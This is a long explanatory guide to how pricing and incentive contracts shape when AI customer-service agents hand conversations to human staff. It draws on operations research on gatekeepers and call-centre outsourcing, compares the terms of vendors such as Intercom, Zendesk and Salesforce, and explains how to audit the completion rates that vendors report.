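Employers had this problem with people long before AI agents existed. Operations researchers use the term *gatekeeper* for a first-line worker who either tries to solve a case or refers it to an expert. Examples include call-centre workers and midwives who can call a doctor.

Shumsky and Pinker's *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and either treats it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve harder problems. Only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem is and how able they are to solve it. If the firm knew both, it could calculate the best referral rate and check that the gatekeeper kept to it.

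A firm might respond with a bonus tied to the referral rate. Shumsky and Pinker show that this doesn't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay a bonus for the number of customers served. One reason is that the referral rate doesn't show how much work a gatekeeper does. A gatekeeper who sees 10 customers and refers 4 has the same rate as one who sees 30 and refers 12. The rate also doesn't show which customers were referred, so a gatekeeper could meet the target by referring the easy ones.

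The best rate also depends on skill, since a weaker gatekeeper should refer more often. If the firm can't tell strong gatekeepers from weak ones, it can offer two pay schemes, designed so that each kind of gatekeeper prefers the one meant for it. Shumsky and Pinker find that a single scheme can sometimes work as well, if it leads both kinds to make the right decisions. A shop choosing between two AI vendors has a similar problem, because it doesn't know how accurate either agent is with its own customers until it has graded some conversations.

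Paying a fixed price for each referral has a different weakness. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos studied people who find a job and must decide whether to do it themselves or pass it to someone better qualified. Diagnosing the job takes effort, and whoever does it learns more about the job than the person who might take it over. Fixed prices then fail because of adverse selection: the better-informed person can pass on bad jobs at the price of good ones. If the two share the income instead, each has less reason to work hard on the job. A fixed fee for handoffs from an AI agent would have a similar fault, because the shop would pay the same for a needless handoff as for one that prevented a serious mistake.

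### Lessons from outsourced call centres

Most call-centre workers are employees, but an AI vendor is a separate business, so research on outsourced call centres is a closer match. *Call Center Outsourcing* (Ren and Zhou, 2008) models a company that sends its calls to an outside centre. The centre decides how many people to employ and how much effort to put into quality, for instance through training or technical support. More effort lets the centre resolve a larger share of calls, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

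If the company pays for every call answered, the centre has no financial reason to work on quality. If it pays for every call resolved, the centre makes some effort, but too little. *Service Outsourcing* (Zhou and Ren, 2010), a review of the field by the same two researchers, explains why. Suppose a resolved call earns the company revenue r, and an unresolved one costs it goodwill g. Resolving one more call is worth r + g to the two businesses together, but the centre receives only its fee, b, and pays for all the effort itself. It therefore stops improving once resolving another call would cost it more than b, although further improvement would be worthwhile until that cost reached r + g.

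The coffee machine example has the same gap. Turning a wrong answer into a right one saves $40 in total, but it is worth only f(1 − q) + k to the vendor. That is about 60 cents if k is 10 cents and $2.50 if k is $2. To prevent 1,000 wrong answers, the vendor would spend at most about $600 in the first case and $2,500 in the second, though the improvement is worth $40,000. A large vendor can use one improvement for all its customers, so it may invest a great deal in accuracy, but it would still reject some improvements that are worth their cost.

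The vendor partly chooses p, which matters for the stopping rate. If the vendor gives the agent a cheaper model, the agent will be wrong more often, and the vendor can either let it make the extra mistakes or have it pass the extra doubtful cases to the shop's staff. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a user delegating a sensitive task, such as summarising medical records, would want a more advanced model than the provider would choose to pay for. Close inspection would help the user reward the better model, but it also costs money. The paper proposes starting with a light check and inspecting more deeply only when the first result justifies it.

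Ren and Zhou designed two contracts that fix the effort problem in their model. In one, the company pays for each resolved call and bears a share of the centre's costs, which requires the centre to reveal a lot about its business. The other resembles a franchise. The centre pays the company for each incoming call and keeps the revenue, while the company contributes to staffing and pays a fixed amount for effort. Under either contract, the centre earns most by doing what is best for the two businesses together, which may not be best for their customers. If a caller gives up a valid refund claim but keeps shopping with the company, the caller's loss doesn't reduce the businesses' combined profit.

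Targets can also lead a call centre to treat the callers they cover unfairly. Zhou and Ren describe a model by Milner and Olsen in which a centre's contract with one client limits the share of calls that wait longer than a set time, and the centre also takes work from other clients. The centre's best policy is to give the contract client's calls priority only when the queue is neither very short nor very long. At the busiest times these callers go to the back of the queue, and the centre still meets its target. Milner and Olsen suggest a penalty that grows faster as the delay gets longer, which gives the centre a reason to treat those callers more fairly.

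None of these outsourcing models includes a handoff. *Outsourcing a Two-Level Service Process* (Lee, Pinker and Shumsky, 2012) adds one. Gatekeepers handle problems up to a certain difficulty, and experts take the harder ones and any the gatekeepers failed to solve. The client wants to keep down the combined cost of staff, waiting and failed attempts. If it outsources only one level, some contract will lead the vendor to make the same decisions the client would have made. Such a contract may not exist when one vendor runs both levels, unless the costs satisfy a condition that Lee and colleagues call unlikely.

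The difference makes sense because a client that employs its own experts sees every referral and knows how much of their time referrals use. When one vendor runs both levels, referrals happen inside the vendor. The client then has to influence two staffing levels and the referral decision through payments for calls, working time, waiting and successful treatment, and these payments rarely get all three right at once.

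A shop that buys an AI agent and keeps its own support staff has outsourced only the gatekeepers, so in theory a good contract is available to it. According to Zhou and Ren, the contract that works in the model pays for each call and for working time and deducts money for waiting, rather than paying a fee per resolution. But working time is an awkward basis for paying software. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* argues that billing an agent by the amount of computing it does creates a moral hazard, meaning the agent's side can profit from choices the customer can't observe. A shop that buys both the AI agent and the human back-up from one company has a harder problem, and should be more careful about who decides when a case moves between them.

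### What happened when a bank penalised transfers

All of these models assume that people respond perfectly to financial incentives. A mid-sized US bank offered a chance to observe how people actually behave. Its call centre serves about three million consumers and small-business owners, and in late 2017 its managers noticed that workers differed greatly in how often they transferred calls about access to online banking. Some transferred under 4% of these calls, while others transferred almost 37%.

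In April 2018 the managers introduced a scorecard that affected bonuses and shifts. *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an ICMI article for call-centre managers, explains the scoring. Every call started at 80 points. The worker gained up to 20 points for finishing in less than 85% of the average time and lost 20 for transferring the call.

A fast transfer could therefore score as much as a slow resolution. The managers wanted workers to transfer long problems quickly and resolve short ones themselves. But once a worker had missed the time limit for the bonus, resolving the call was worth 80 points and transferring it was worth 60, no matter how much longer the call took. So a worker who found out late that a problem was difficult had a reason to keep trying instead of transferring it.

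The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after it. The workers who transferred most, roughly the top 15%, didn't show the same drop. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the figures don't show whether customers were better off.

Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2023), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, tested whether people respond to such a penalty in proportion to its size. Participants recruited online played a call-centre worker with limited time. Their first attempt at a request took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, they could make a slower second attempt that was certain to succeed, or transfer the request and start on the next one. They earned 100 points for each request they resolved, and some also lost 10 points for each transfer.

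The researchers could calculate how much a transfer was worth in each version of the game. Without a penalty, someone who always transfers after a failed attempt earns an average of 50 points per 10 units of time, or 5 points a unit. If a second attempt takes 25 units, someone who always makes one needs an average of 22.5 units per request and earns about 4.4 points a unit. Always transferring therefore earns 12.5% more.

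With the penalty, always transferring earns 4.5 points a unit. If the second attempt now takes 30 units, always making that attempt earns 4 points a unit, so transferring again earns 12.5% more. A perfect player would transfer every time in both versions. Real players make mistakes, but they should transfer about equally often in both, because a mistake loses the same share of points. They actually transferred 65% of the time without the penalty and 55% of the time with it.

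The analysis of all seven versions, with 273 participants, confirmed the pattern. Where transferring and continuing paid the same, the penalty lowered the transfer rate by 14.4 percentage points more than the payoffs justified. The effect almost disappeared when the right choice was more obvious. In a pair of versions where transferring paid about 25% more, the transfer rate was 68% without the penalty and 66% with it.

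Hathaway and colleagues found that neither dislike of losses nor short-sightedness alone explained the result. They think it more likely that the penalty complicated the calculation and people fell back on a simple rule of avoiding transfers. Players with the penalty didn't make more mistakes overall, but they tended to err by holding on to requests. In a second experiment, players could see whether another customer was waiting, which makes a transfer more valuable. They transferred more when someone was waiting, and by about the right amount.

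The researchers suggest that transfers at the bank may have fallen too far. That is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it, because players lost one cent per transfer and weren't helping real customers. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size of 14.4 points.

### What carries over to software

An AI agent earns no bonus that it could protect by keeping a call, but the vendor's staff do respond to money, and they choose the model, the instructions and the default settings. If they calculate the vendor's threshold on a spreadsheet, they needn't overreact to a lost fee. However, a product team with a target for completed conversations might well treat every handoff as a failure, much as the players did. The experiment gives some reason to expect this but doesn't test it.

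Hidden information is less of a problem with AI agents than with employees, because a shop can give an agent the same test conversation as often as it likes and grade the transcripts, while a manager can't give one employee the same difficult caller fifty times. The effort problem is almost the same, because the vendor pays to improve the agent but receives only part of the benefit.

Busy people have a reason to pass work on. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, found that when midwives in a maternity hospital had a high workload, they referred more cases to specialists and rationed epidurals for women with less complex needs. An AI agent can take on many more conversations without getting tired or falling behind, so its own workload gives it no such reason to stop for a human.

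Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, included this difference in a model of both chatbots and live workers. A live worker should sometimes transfer a customer early because others are waiting. The chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it makes every attempt its developers have programmed before transferring a customer. The model draws on interviews with BlackBeltHelp, which provides customer service for universities and colleges. Its clients paid for engineers to train the chatbot, but paid nothing per resolved request. A chatbot can therefore take a long time to transfer customers even when the vendor earns nothing extra from the delay.

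The customer's time still matters to the firm in the model, because customers who expect a long or frustrating chat may choose another channel or leave. That protects customers only if they know in advance how the chatbot performs and have somewhere else to go. The model also assumes that a chatbot has a fixed list of things to try. An agent built on a large language model can keep inventing new attempts, and each one uses computing that somebody pays for, so a sensible limit on attempts matters more. One reason for optimism is that, in the model, a chatbot that handles some of the traffic can let live workers spend longer on the remaining customers.

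*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines whether a person or an algorithm should decide which cases go to an expert. A human gatekeeper can pick up on what the paper calls soft information, meaning cues that aren't in the data, such as a caller's hesitation over a question. But nobody else can verify this information, so the firm can't write a contract that fully controls how the gatekeeper uses it, and the gatekeeper may refer too many or too few cases for personal reasons. In the paper's model, an algorithm has no such personal reasons, but it also lacks the soft information.

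When there is little soft information, the paper's condition for preferring the algorithm is approximately

|a| > √v,

where a measures how far the gatekeeper's own interests distort referrals, and v measures how much cases vary in ways that only the human can detect. A firm with loyal staff and unusual cases should leave the decision to people. A firm whose staff have strong reasons to refer wrongly, and whose cases are mostly alike, should prefer the algorithm. More soft information can also reduce the harm from the gatekeeper's own interests, which may help to explain why people still do this work where cases are uncertain.

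The assumption that an algorithm has no interests of its own is reasonable for a firm that builds and tunes it for itself. It fails when the firm buys the algorithm from a vendor with a threshold below zero. The firm then loses the soft information, and the vendor's income still distorts its decisions. The condition compares a² with v. As a rough extension, if the vendor's interests distort the algorithm by an amount b, the comparison becomes a² against v + b². With a at 3 and v at 4, the algorithm is better without this distortion, because 9 is greater than 4. If b is 2.5, v + b² is 10.25, and the human gatekeeper is better. A modern AI agent talks to the customer and can pick up some of what the paper treats as soft information, which would lower v but not b.

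*Algorithmic Gatekeeping* also considers having an algorithm screen cases before the human gatekeeper sees them. This reduces under-referral but not over-referral, probably because the screen can send a hard case directly to an expert before the gatekeeper can keep it, but can't stop the gatekeeper from referring the cases that remain. A shop could do the same with an AI vendor by running its own simple filter that sends every refund request after day 30 to its staff before the vendor's agent sees it. That would limit the damage from an agent that stops too rarely. If the agent stops too often, the filter doesn't help, and the shop has to change the agent's settings or what the vendor earns from a stop.

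## Reading the vendor's price list

A buyer can often work out from a vendor's published prices what the vendor earns when its agent stops for a human. The headline price is rarely enough, because the rules that matter tend to be on a billing help page. Whatever the pricing method, the buyer needs to know what the vendor earns when the agent is right, when it is wrong, and when it stops.

### Seats, credits and conversations

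Business software vendors have traditionally charged *per seat*, a monthly fee for each employee who uses the product. Under this pricing, the vendor earns nothing extra from another conversation, whether or not the agent hands it to a human, although more handoffs may eventually lead the vendor to sell more seats.

A vendor that charges for staff seats may earn very little from each handoff to a human. Intercom sells Fin together with a helpdesk, the software in which a shop's staff read and answer messages, for $0.99 per outcome plus at least $29 a month per seat. If an employee reviews 50 conversations a day, or about 1,000 a month, each handoff brings in about 3 cents in seat fees, compared with 99 cents for the resolution it replaces. Adding Copilot, an AI assistant for staff that costs $35 a month, would raise the seat revenue per handoff to about 6 cents. A seat would have to cost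 nearly $1,000 a month for Intercom to earn as much from a handoff as from a resolution. Sierra's objection to vendors that sell both seats and agents is stronger where seats are expensive or bring in most of the revenue.

Some vendors charge *per token or credit*. A token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, and a credit is a unit that the vendor defines. The vendor earns money whenever the agent works, even if the result is wrong, and earns more if a wrong answer brings the customer back for a second attempt. A handoff ends the work, so the vendor loses the revenue that further attempts would have brought in. A clarifying question costs the vendor much less, because the agent continues once the customer replies. This all assumes that the vendor profits on each credit. A vendor that sells credits at a loss would prefer the agent to finish quickly.

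A vendor that charges *per conversation* earns the same fee whether the agent answers correctly, answers wrongly or hands over to a human, and it saves on computing if the agent hands over early. Here too, a wrong answer can bring in a second fee if the customer starts a new conversation. Zendesk, a large vendor of customer-service software, uses this weakness in its sales pitch. In CX Today's *Zendesk Outlines Its Unique Pricing Strategy for AI Agents*, Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, describes an airline's AI that failed to sort out a problem with his flight, and says the airline's vendor "likely still charged them $2". He was guessing about the bill, but a vendor that charges per conversation would have charged for that one.

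### What Fin's terms reward

Intercom used to charge for each conversation that Fin resolved. Since 12 March 2026, according to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, it has charged for "outcomes", which also include some handoffs. The shop pays for at most one outcome per conversation.

Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer writes something like "that helped". It counts an *assumed resolution* when the customer asks for nothing more. When Fin works inside another company's helpdesk, *Fin pricing* requires only 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer. Intercom also charges when a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves, as Sher acknowledges in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The standard for phone calls is even looser. Intercom counts an outcome if the caller asks a question and gets at least one answer before the call ends.

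If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom charges nothing, because Fin's last message wasn't an answer. The shop therefore doesn't pay for half-finished conversations, but asking becomes riskier for Intercom than guessing. Suppose one customer in five leaves after Fin's first message, whatever it contains. In the coffee machine case, Fin could reply at once that the return is too late, and Intercom would collect 99 cents from each customer who leaves. If Fin first asked for the neighbour's message, Intercom would collect nothing from those customers, or about 20 cents less per conversation on average.

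Most handoffs are free. The shop pays nothing when Fin hands over because a customer asked for a person or showed frustration, or because one of the shop's general escalation rules applied. But it pays 99 cents when Fin completes a Procedure (a set of steps the shop has written for one kind of case) that ends in a handoff.

The shop can therefore get almost the same handoff at two prices. Intercom charges nothing if the shop adds a general rule that refund requests after day 30 go to staff. It charges 99 cents per conversation if the shop writes a Procedure in which Fin collects the order number and the customer's explanation before passing the case to the returns team. For the 400 conversations that the example shop should hand over, the difference is $396. A review costs $8, so the Procedure pays for itself if the details it collects shorten the review by about an eighth.

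If a vendor earns as much from a handoff as from a resolution, it can have a reason to want too many handoffs, as the earlier calculation showed. However, the shop writes the Procedures, so it controls which cases they send to staff. A shop should be a little wary if the vendor's set-up advice replaces free escalation rules with paid Procedures.

In sales, Fin's prices give Intercom a much stronger incentive to hand over to a human. Sher lists a fee of $9.99 when Fin finds that a potential buyer meets the shop's criteria and, for example, books a call with the sales team, and 99 cents when Fin finds that the person doesn't meet them. With a doubtful lead, Intercom therefore earns ten times as much if Fin takes up a salesperson's time.

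The terms also conflict on whether a shop pays when a customer wants a human. Intercom promises not to charge if a customer explicitly asks for one at any point. But according to Sher, if the shop has set Fin to collect information first and the customer goes silent without providing it, the conversation still counts as resolved and the shop pays. A shop could therefore be charged for a customer who wanted a person and gave up when Fin asked for an order number. A shop that uses this setting should ask Intercom which rule applies.

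### Zendesk's outcome plans

Zendesk uses several pricing schemes at once. On its older plans, it charges $1.50 for each resolution by the AI agent if the buyer commits in advance and $2 otherwise, as Tutova reports in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (2026). It does not charge for escalations.

In May 2026 Zendesk introduced finer tiers. If the customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours of the agent's answer, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent dealt with the request. A conversation that passes is a "verified resolution" and counts against the allowance in the buyer's plan. One that fails is a "contained resolution" and doesn't count. Neither does an "assisted escalation", which staff had to finish, even if the agent had already confirmed who the customer was and collected the details. With this check, Zendesk should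 get paid for fewer wrong answers than if it relied on the customer's silence alone.

The newest scheme, Zendesk Unlimited, dates from November 2026 and drops the charge for seats. Buyers set an "outcome budget" and pay from $0.99 for a conversational outcome and $0.15 for an operational one, such as a back-office task. It is still in early access, and the older plans remain on sale. Zendesk evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness. The definition of a conversational outcome matters most for whether an agent stops for a human. Tutova quotes it as an eligible issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both".

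If Zendesk applies that definition as written, it can earn its fee even when the shop's own staff do the work. Suppose staff resolve 95% of the conversations they receive, so that a handoff earns Zendesk about 94 cents on average. With the numbers from the coffee machine example and a loss to Zendesk of 10 cents per wrong answer, Zendesk would earn the most if the agent handed over exactly the 400 conversations that the shop would want reviewed. If the fee covered only AI resolutions, Zendesk would earn the most if the agent handed over none. If the fee also covered staff resolutions but each wrong answer cost Zendesk $2, it would earn the most if the agent handed over all 1,000. Zendesk would lose customers if it went that far, but it would still have an incentive to hand over too many conversations rather than too few.

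The definition also makes approvals cheaper for the vendor. David Hall-Johnston, Zendesk's technology chief for Asia-Pacific, describes one such approval in an interview for *Zendesk moves beyond ticket closures with outcome-based AI* (Caruana, 2026). A customer chats with an AI while a person in the background decides whether to approve the request. The coffee machine refund could work like this, and Zendesk could still collect its fee.

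Budget limits can also cause stops. On its tiered plans, Zendesk lets the buyer choose to pay extra when the allowance runs out or pause the features that use it. If the AI agent pauses, staff get the easy conversations as well as the doubtful ones. Intercom also lets shops set a hard limit on outcomes. An auditor who sees the stopping rate jump late in the billing period should check the budget before looking for a fault in the agent.

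### Salesforce, Sierra and OpenAI

Salesforce, a customer-management software company, has no single price for Agentforce, its range of AI agents. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) lists credits, conversations, users and resolutions among the units Salesforce charges by. Two companies could therefore buy similar agents but give Salesforce opposite incentives over how often those agents stop for a human. A buyer who asks another company how often its Agentforce agent hands over to a human should also ask how that company pays for the agent.

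One of these products, Help Agent, costs $2 per resolution. Salesforce doesn't charge if the user asks for a human or abandons the session, according to *Salesforce cobra 2 dólares por ticket resuelto* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish article that is sceptical about the small print. The article raises the question of what happens when a generic answer technically closes the chat without solving the problem. How often Salesforce charges depends heavily on how it tells a user who abandoned the session from one who got an answer and had nothing more to say, because both go silent.

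Salesforce also charges for some of the work that agents do with its data. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reports that agents that act more autonomously will use up "flex credits" when they connect through Salesforce's MCP server (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to link AI agents to other software). A shop might then pay one vendor per resolution for the agent and pay Salesforce for the agent's use of customer records. The agent's vendor would have little reason to limit the agent's searches before a handoff, since the shop pays for them.

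Sierra agrees with its buyers on what counts as an outcome, so its incentive depends on the contract. For support conversations, that incentive may resemble Fin's. But if a contract pays for each subscriber who decides not to cancel, the vendor loses the fee when its agent hands a subscriber to an employee who would process the cancellation. A subscriber who gives up in the middle of the chat may be counted as a success. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to make a human employee hard to reach.

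OpenAI has also started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. A buyer offered these terms should ask for a written definition of "completes". Because OpenAI also trains the model behind the agent, this pricing could in principle affect how readily the model asks questions for all of OpenAI's customers. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

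The terms with fixed prices differ most in what they charge for a handoff.

| What happens | Fin | Zendesk tiers | Zendesk Unlimited | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is right and the customer asks for nothing more | $0.99 | Uses the allowance if it passes the check | From $0.99 | $2 |
| The agent is wrong and the customer goes silent | $0.99 | Uses the allowance if it passes the check | From $0.99 if Zendesk counts it | $2, unless Salesforce treats it as abandoned |
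| The customer asks for a person | Usually free | Free | From $0.99 if staff resolve an eligible issue | Free |
| The agent follows the shop's Procedure and hands over | $0.99 | Free | From $0.99 if staff resolve an eligible issue | Free |

### The vendors' case for outcome pricing

Vendors argue that outcome pricing gives them the same interests as their customers, and much of the argument is sound. When vendors charge per seat or per conversation, the buyer pays even if the agent fails, and the vendor may not lose revenue until the contract comes up for renewal. Under Fin's terms, Intercom earns $594 if the agent resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations and $693 if it resolves 700, so it gains from better answers straight away.

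This pricing also puts more of the risk of failure on the vendor, which is better able to reduce it. A shop can improve its help articles, but it can't retrain the model or rebuild the software around it. In *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects*, an analysis for the advisory firm Info-Tech, Gulrajani points out that charging only for verified resolutions moves the financial risk of failures onto Zendesk. Eggemeier told Tutova that when Zendesk began charging for resolutions in August 2024, it didn't know whether the change would help or hurt it in the short or medium term.

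Some of the terms reduce the vendor's own revenue, which suggests that it considers more than next month's fees. Fin hands frustrated customers to a person by default, which costs Intercom its fee. Sher advises shops to add escalation rules so that fewer frustrated customers count as resolved. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even if it has already billed the shop.

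Because escalations are free, the shop also keeps some control. It can add as many general rules for handing over to a person as it likes, and its bill from the vendor will go down. Hall-Johnston told Caruana that Zendesk's customers decide where the AI should stop and people should step in. The outside research firm Forrester also accepts the main argument, writing in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* that paying for verified resolutions "aligns commercial models with business outcomes".

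### How far the argument holds

The argument is strongest when the only possible results are a good answer and a failure. A sensible handoff is a third possibility, but most of these terms pay the vendor the same for it as for a failure. Intercom lists a customer's request for a human under "No charge for unsuccessful attempts". Its fee gives it good reason to make Fin right more often, as it claims, but no reason to make Fin better at recognising the cases it should hand to a human.

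The vendor usually decides whether an outcome occurred. Gulrajani observes that Zendesk defines a resolution, verifies its own claim and then bills for the result. Zendesk uses a language model to judge the text of the conversation, which may not be enough to tell whether the problem was resolved. If the agent misreads the returns policy and refuses a refund in a clear, polite message, the transcript could easily look like a successful resolution.

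Marketing material can make the test for billing sound stricter than it is. According to *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by the payments company Stripe, Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue. Under Intercom's current terms, it can also charge when the customer doesn't reply.

Waiting periods catch only mistakes that customers notice quickly. If the agent promises a refund within five working days but never issues it, the customer has no reason to complain until the following week, after Fin's 24-hour and Zendesk's 72-hour waiting periods have ended. Intercom would cancel the charge if the customer came back to the same conversation. Its published rule doesn't cover a customer who phones the shop or starts a new conversation, so the charge might stand.

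A shop that wants to dispute a charge can at least find the conversation. Intercom's reports identify the conversations that produced a fee, and Zendesk shows which tier it gave each conversation and why. This is more useful than a monthly total because staff can read a sample and check whether customers got help. It is less clear who wins if the shop and the vendor disagree. Gulrajani recommends asking Zendesk how it settles disputes, whether reopened cases count against it, and whether buyers can audit the verification themselves.

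Even a successful dispute recovers only the 99 cents, so Intercom earns the same as if Fin had handed the conversation to a human. As the earlier example of a perfect audit showed, losing the fee for wrong answers may not be enough to make the agent stop. A larger penalty has to come from the rest of the contract.

Outcome pricing is probably better for most buyers than paying for every conversation. It gives the vendor a reason to fix bad answers, and the buyer can see what each success costs. But it doesn't show that the vendor wants the agent to stop for a human at the right time.

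### How common outcome pricing is

There doesn't seem to be a good survey of how many companies pay for their agents by outcome, or of what share of conversations they pay for this way. Counting the vendors that offer such a plan would exaggerate its use, since a vendor can advertise a plan that few customers choose.

Outcome pricing looks well established among specialist sellers of customer-service agents. Gulrajani notes that Decagon, Sierra and Ada had been billing for resolutions for some time before Zendesk promoted the idea heavily in 2026. The larger software companies have been more cautious. Salesforce and ServiceNow have added usage-based charges, but Gulrajani thinks moving their main customer base to outcome pricing would put too much revenue at risk. Zendesk has charged for resolutions since August 2024, but only Zendesk Unlimited, which is still in early access, drops the charge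 for seats. OpenAI's offer is limited to some major customers. Many buyers will therefore see outcome pricing as one option alongside seats or credits, and some will pay in more than one way for the same agent.

Before signing, a buyer can find the vendor's form of pricing below and ask the vendor the question given for it. If the vendor combines several forms, it helps to ask about each charge separately and then add up what the vendor would earn from a typical handoff.

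| How the vendor charges | Direction of the push | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Per seat | Slightly towards more stops, if handoffs lead the buyer to keep more seats | How much less would we pay you if the agent took over half of our staff's conversations? |
| Per token or credit | Towards fewer handoffs and longer attempts | How much can the agent spend on one conversation before it has to hand over? |
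| Per conversation | Towards early handoffs, unless they put the renewal at risk | Do we pay again if a customer comes back about the same problem? |
| Per resolution by the AI | Towards fewer stops | Do you charge when the customer goes silent, and how long do we have to reverse the charge? |
| Per resolution or configured handoff | Towards fewer unplanned handoffs and more configured ones | Which of these handoffs would be free if we set them up differently? |
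| Per issue resolved by AI or staff | Towards more stops than a fee for AI resolutions alone | Do we pay the full fee when our own staff do most of the work? |
| Per qualified sales lead | Towards more handoffs to sales staff | Do we get the fee back if the lead didn't meet our criteria? |
| Negotiated outcome | Depends on the definition | Here are twenty of our past conversations. What would you have charged for each? |

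## Checking what a completion rate counts

A vendor may bill for one set of conversations and calculate the completion rate on its dashboard from another. Intercom charges for the handoffs at the end of Fin's Procedures but leaves them out of Fin's resolution rate. Zendesk doesn't charge for "contained" resolutions but now includes them in its automated resolution rate, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). A buyer who has read the price list therefore still has to check which conversations the rate includes.

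### How the same conversations give different rates

The company calculating a completion rate chooses which conversations to include and which of those count as finished. Customer-service companies use several names for the rate. According to Fini's *Chatbot containment rate*, a vendor's glossary entry, a *deflection rate* counts contacts that never reached a human queue, including visits to a help page where no conversation with the agent began. A *containment rate* is usually the share of the agent's conversations that never went to a person. A *resolution rate* is supposed to count solved problems, though vendors differ on what they accept as evidence. The *retrial rate* is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set period.

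Suppose the shop's 1,000 conversations end as follows (the numbers are invented). The agent answers 600 customers, of whom 120 write that the answer helped and 480 go silent. Within seven days, 150 of the 600 come back about the same problem. Another 100 customers leave after the agent asks them a question, and 50 say hello and nothing else. The agent hands the other 250 to staff, 50 of them in its first message.

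| What counts as finished | Finished | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer never reached a person | 750 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Confirmed or assumed resolution, leaving out greetings and first-message handoffs | 600 | 900 | 67% |
| Confirmed or assumed resolution | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Confirmed or assumed resolution, and no repeat contact within seven days | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Confirmed resolution only | 120 | 1,000 | 12% |

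A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these five figures. The lowest is almost certainly an underestimate, since many satisfied customers don't say thank you, and the highest includes 150 people who never got an answer. None of them measures how many customers got the right answer.

Real definitions differ in these ways. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a help page for its agent-building software, distinguishes "resolved confirmed" from "resolved implied". For agents that plan their own steps, a session counts as "resolved implied" if it times out while the agent isn't waiting for a reply. If the user never really engages with the agent, the session gets no outcome. Developers can also set the outcome in a tool's code, including "resolved confirmed", so it is worth checking that a customer actually confirmed the resolution. Microsoft records an escalation once the agent triggers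 a transfer, whether or not the customer reaches anyone.

Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API* includes a stricter measure, the percentage of contained sessions in which the user doesn't call back within 24 hours. Google lists handoffs, callbacks and abandoned sessions as separate rates. A session would still count as a success if the customer called back on the third day.

Definitions also change. Until 18 May 2026, Zendesk divided verified resolutions by all conversations. Since then it has added contained resolutions to the numerator. If a shop had 400 verified resolutions, 200 contained ones, 300 escalations and 100 conversations in which the agent did nothing useful, its rate would have gone from 40% to 60% with no change in how customers were treated. Zendesk told customers to expect a rise. It also applied the new definitions to conversations up to two years old, so the dashboard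 may show no jump, but a report saved in April no longer matches it.

### How to audit the rate

The first step is to get the definition in writing. It should state which conversations are in the denominator, how long a silence has to last, what happens when an employee joins in, and when the definition last changed. A spoken explanation isn't enough. Intercom said at its own event that a conversation wouldn't count as a Fin resolution if a member of staff replied after Fin. An Intercom employee corrects this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on the company's customer forum. The conversation does count if the customer got an answer from Fin and didn't ask for more help. Some of the conversations that Fin "resolved" may therefore include work by the shop's staff.

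The shop itself should next draw a random sample of the conversations that ended in silence. These make up more than half of the total in the illustration and are the hardest to interpret. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, point out that when customers leave a text chat without notice, it is unclear whether they were served or gave up. The shop should separate silence after an answer from silence after a question, because a clarifying question is also a stop, and a count of handoffs won't include a needless question that drove the customer away.

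The next step is to match the sample to later contacts from the same customers, by phone and email as well as chat. These contacts should cover a period long enough for a customer to discover a mistake. A customer can take more than a week to notice that the agent never issued a promised refund, so two weeks is safer than one. An employee should check that each later contact is about the same problem.

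The result needs a comparison with human staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers customer-service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. People handled over 98% of those chats without an AI agent, yet 43% of the chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A retrial rate of 25%, as in the illustration, might be poor for a shop that sells coffee machines and excellent for one that sorts out disputed payments.

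Some customers give up without coming back, so the shop also has to contact a few of those who stayed silent. It need only ask, "Did you get what you contacted us about?" Many people won't reply, which makes the results uncertain. Suppose the shop writes to 200 customers, 80 reply, and 56 of them say yes. That is 70% of the replies, but the share among all 200 could be anything from 28% to 88%, depending on how the other 120 would have answered. Telephoning some of those 120 would narrow the range more than writing to another 200 customers.

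After that, staff should re-grade a sample of transcripts without seeing how the vendor labelled them. They also need the order and refund records, or they will miss a wrong refusal that sounds reasonable. The sample has to include handoffs, because completed conversations can't show whether the agent made needless ones. Graders can use two questions from *SCOPE* (2026), a paper about turning written policies into automated checks: did the conversation as a whole warrant a handoff, and did the agent's last reply make one? Answering them separately helps to stop a grader from assuming that a handoff was necessary because it happened. Under the paper's fairly strict test, opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as a handoff, but giving the customer a phone number doesn't.

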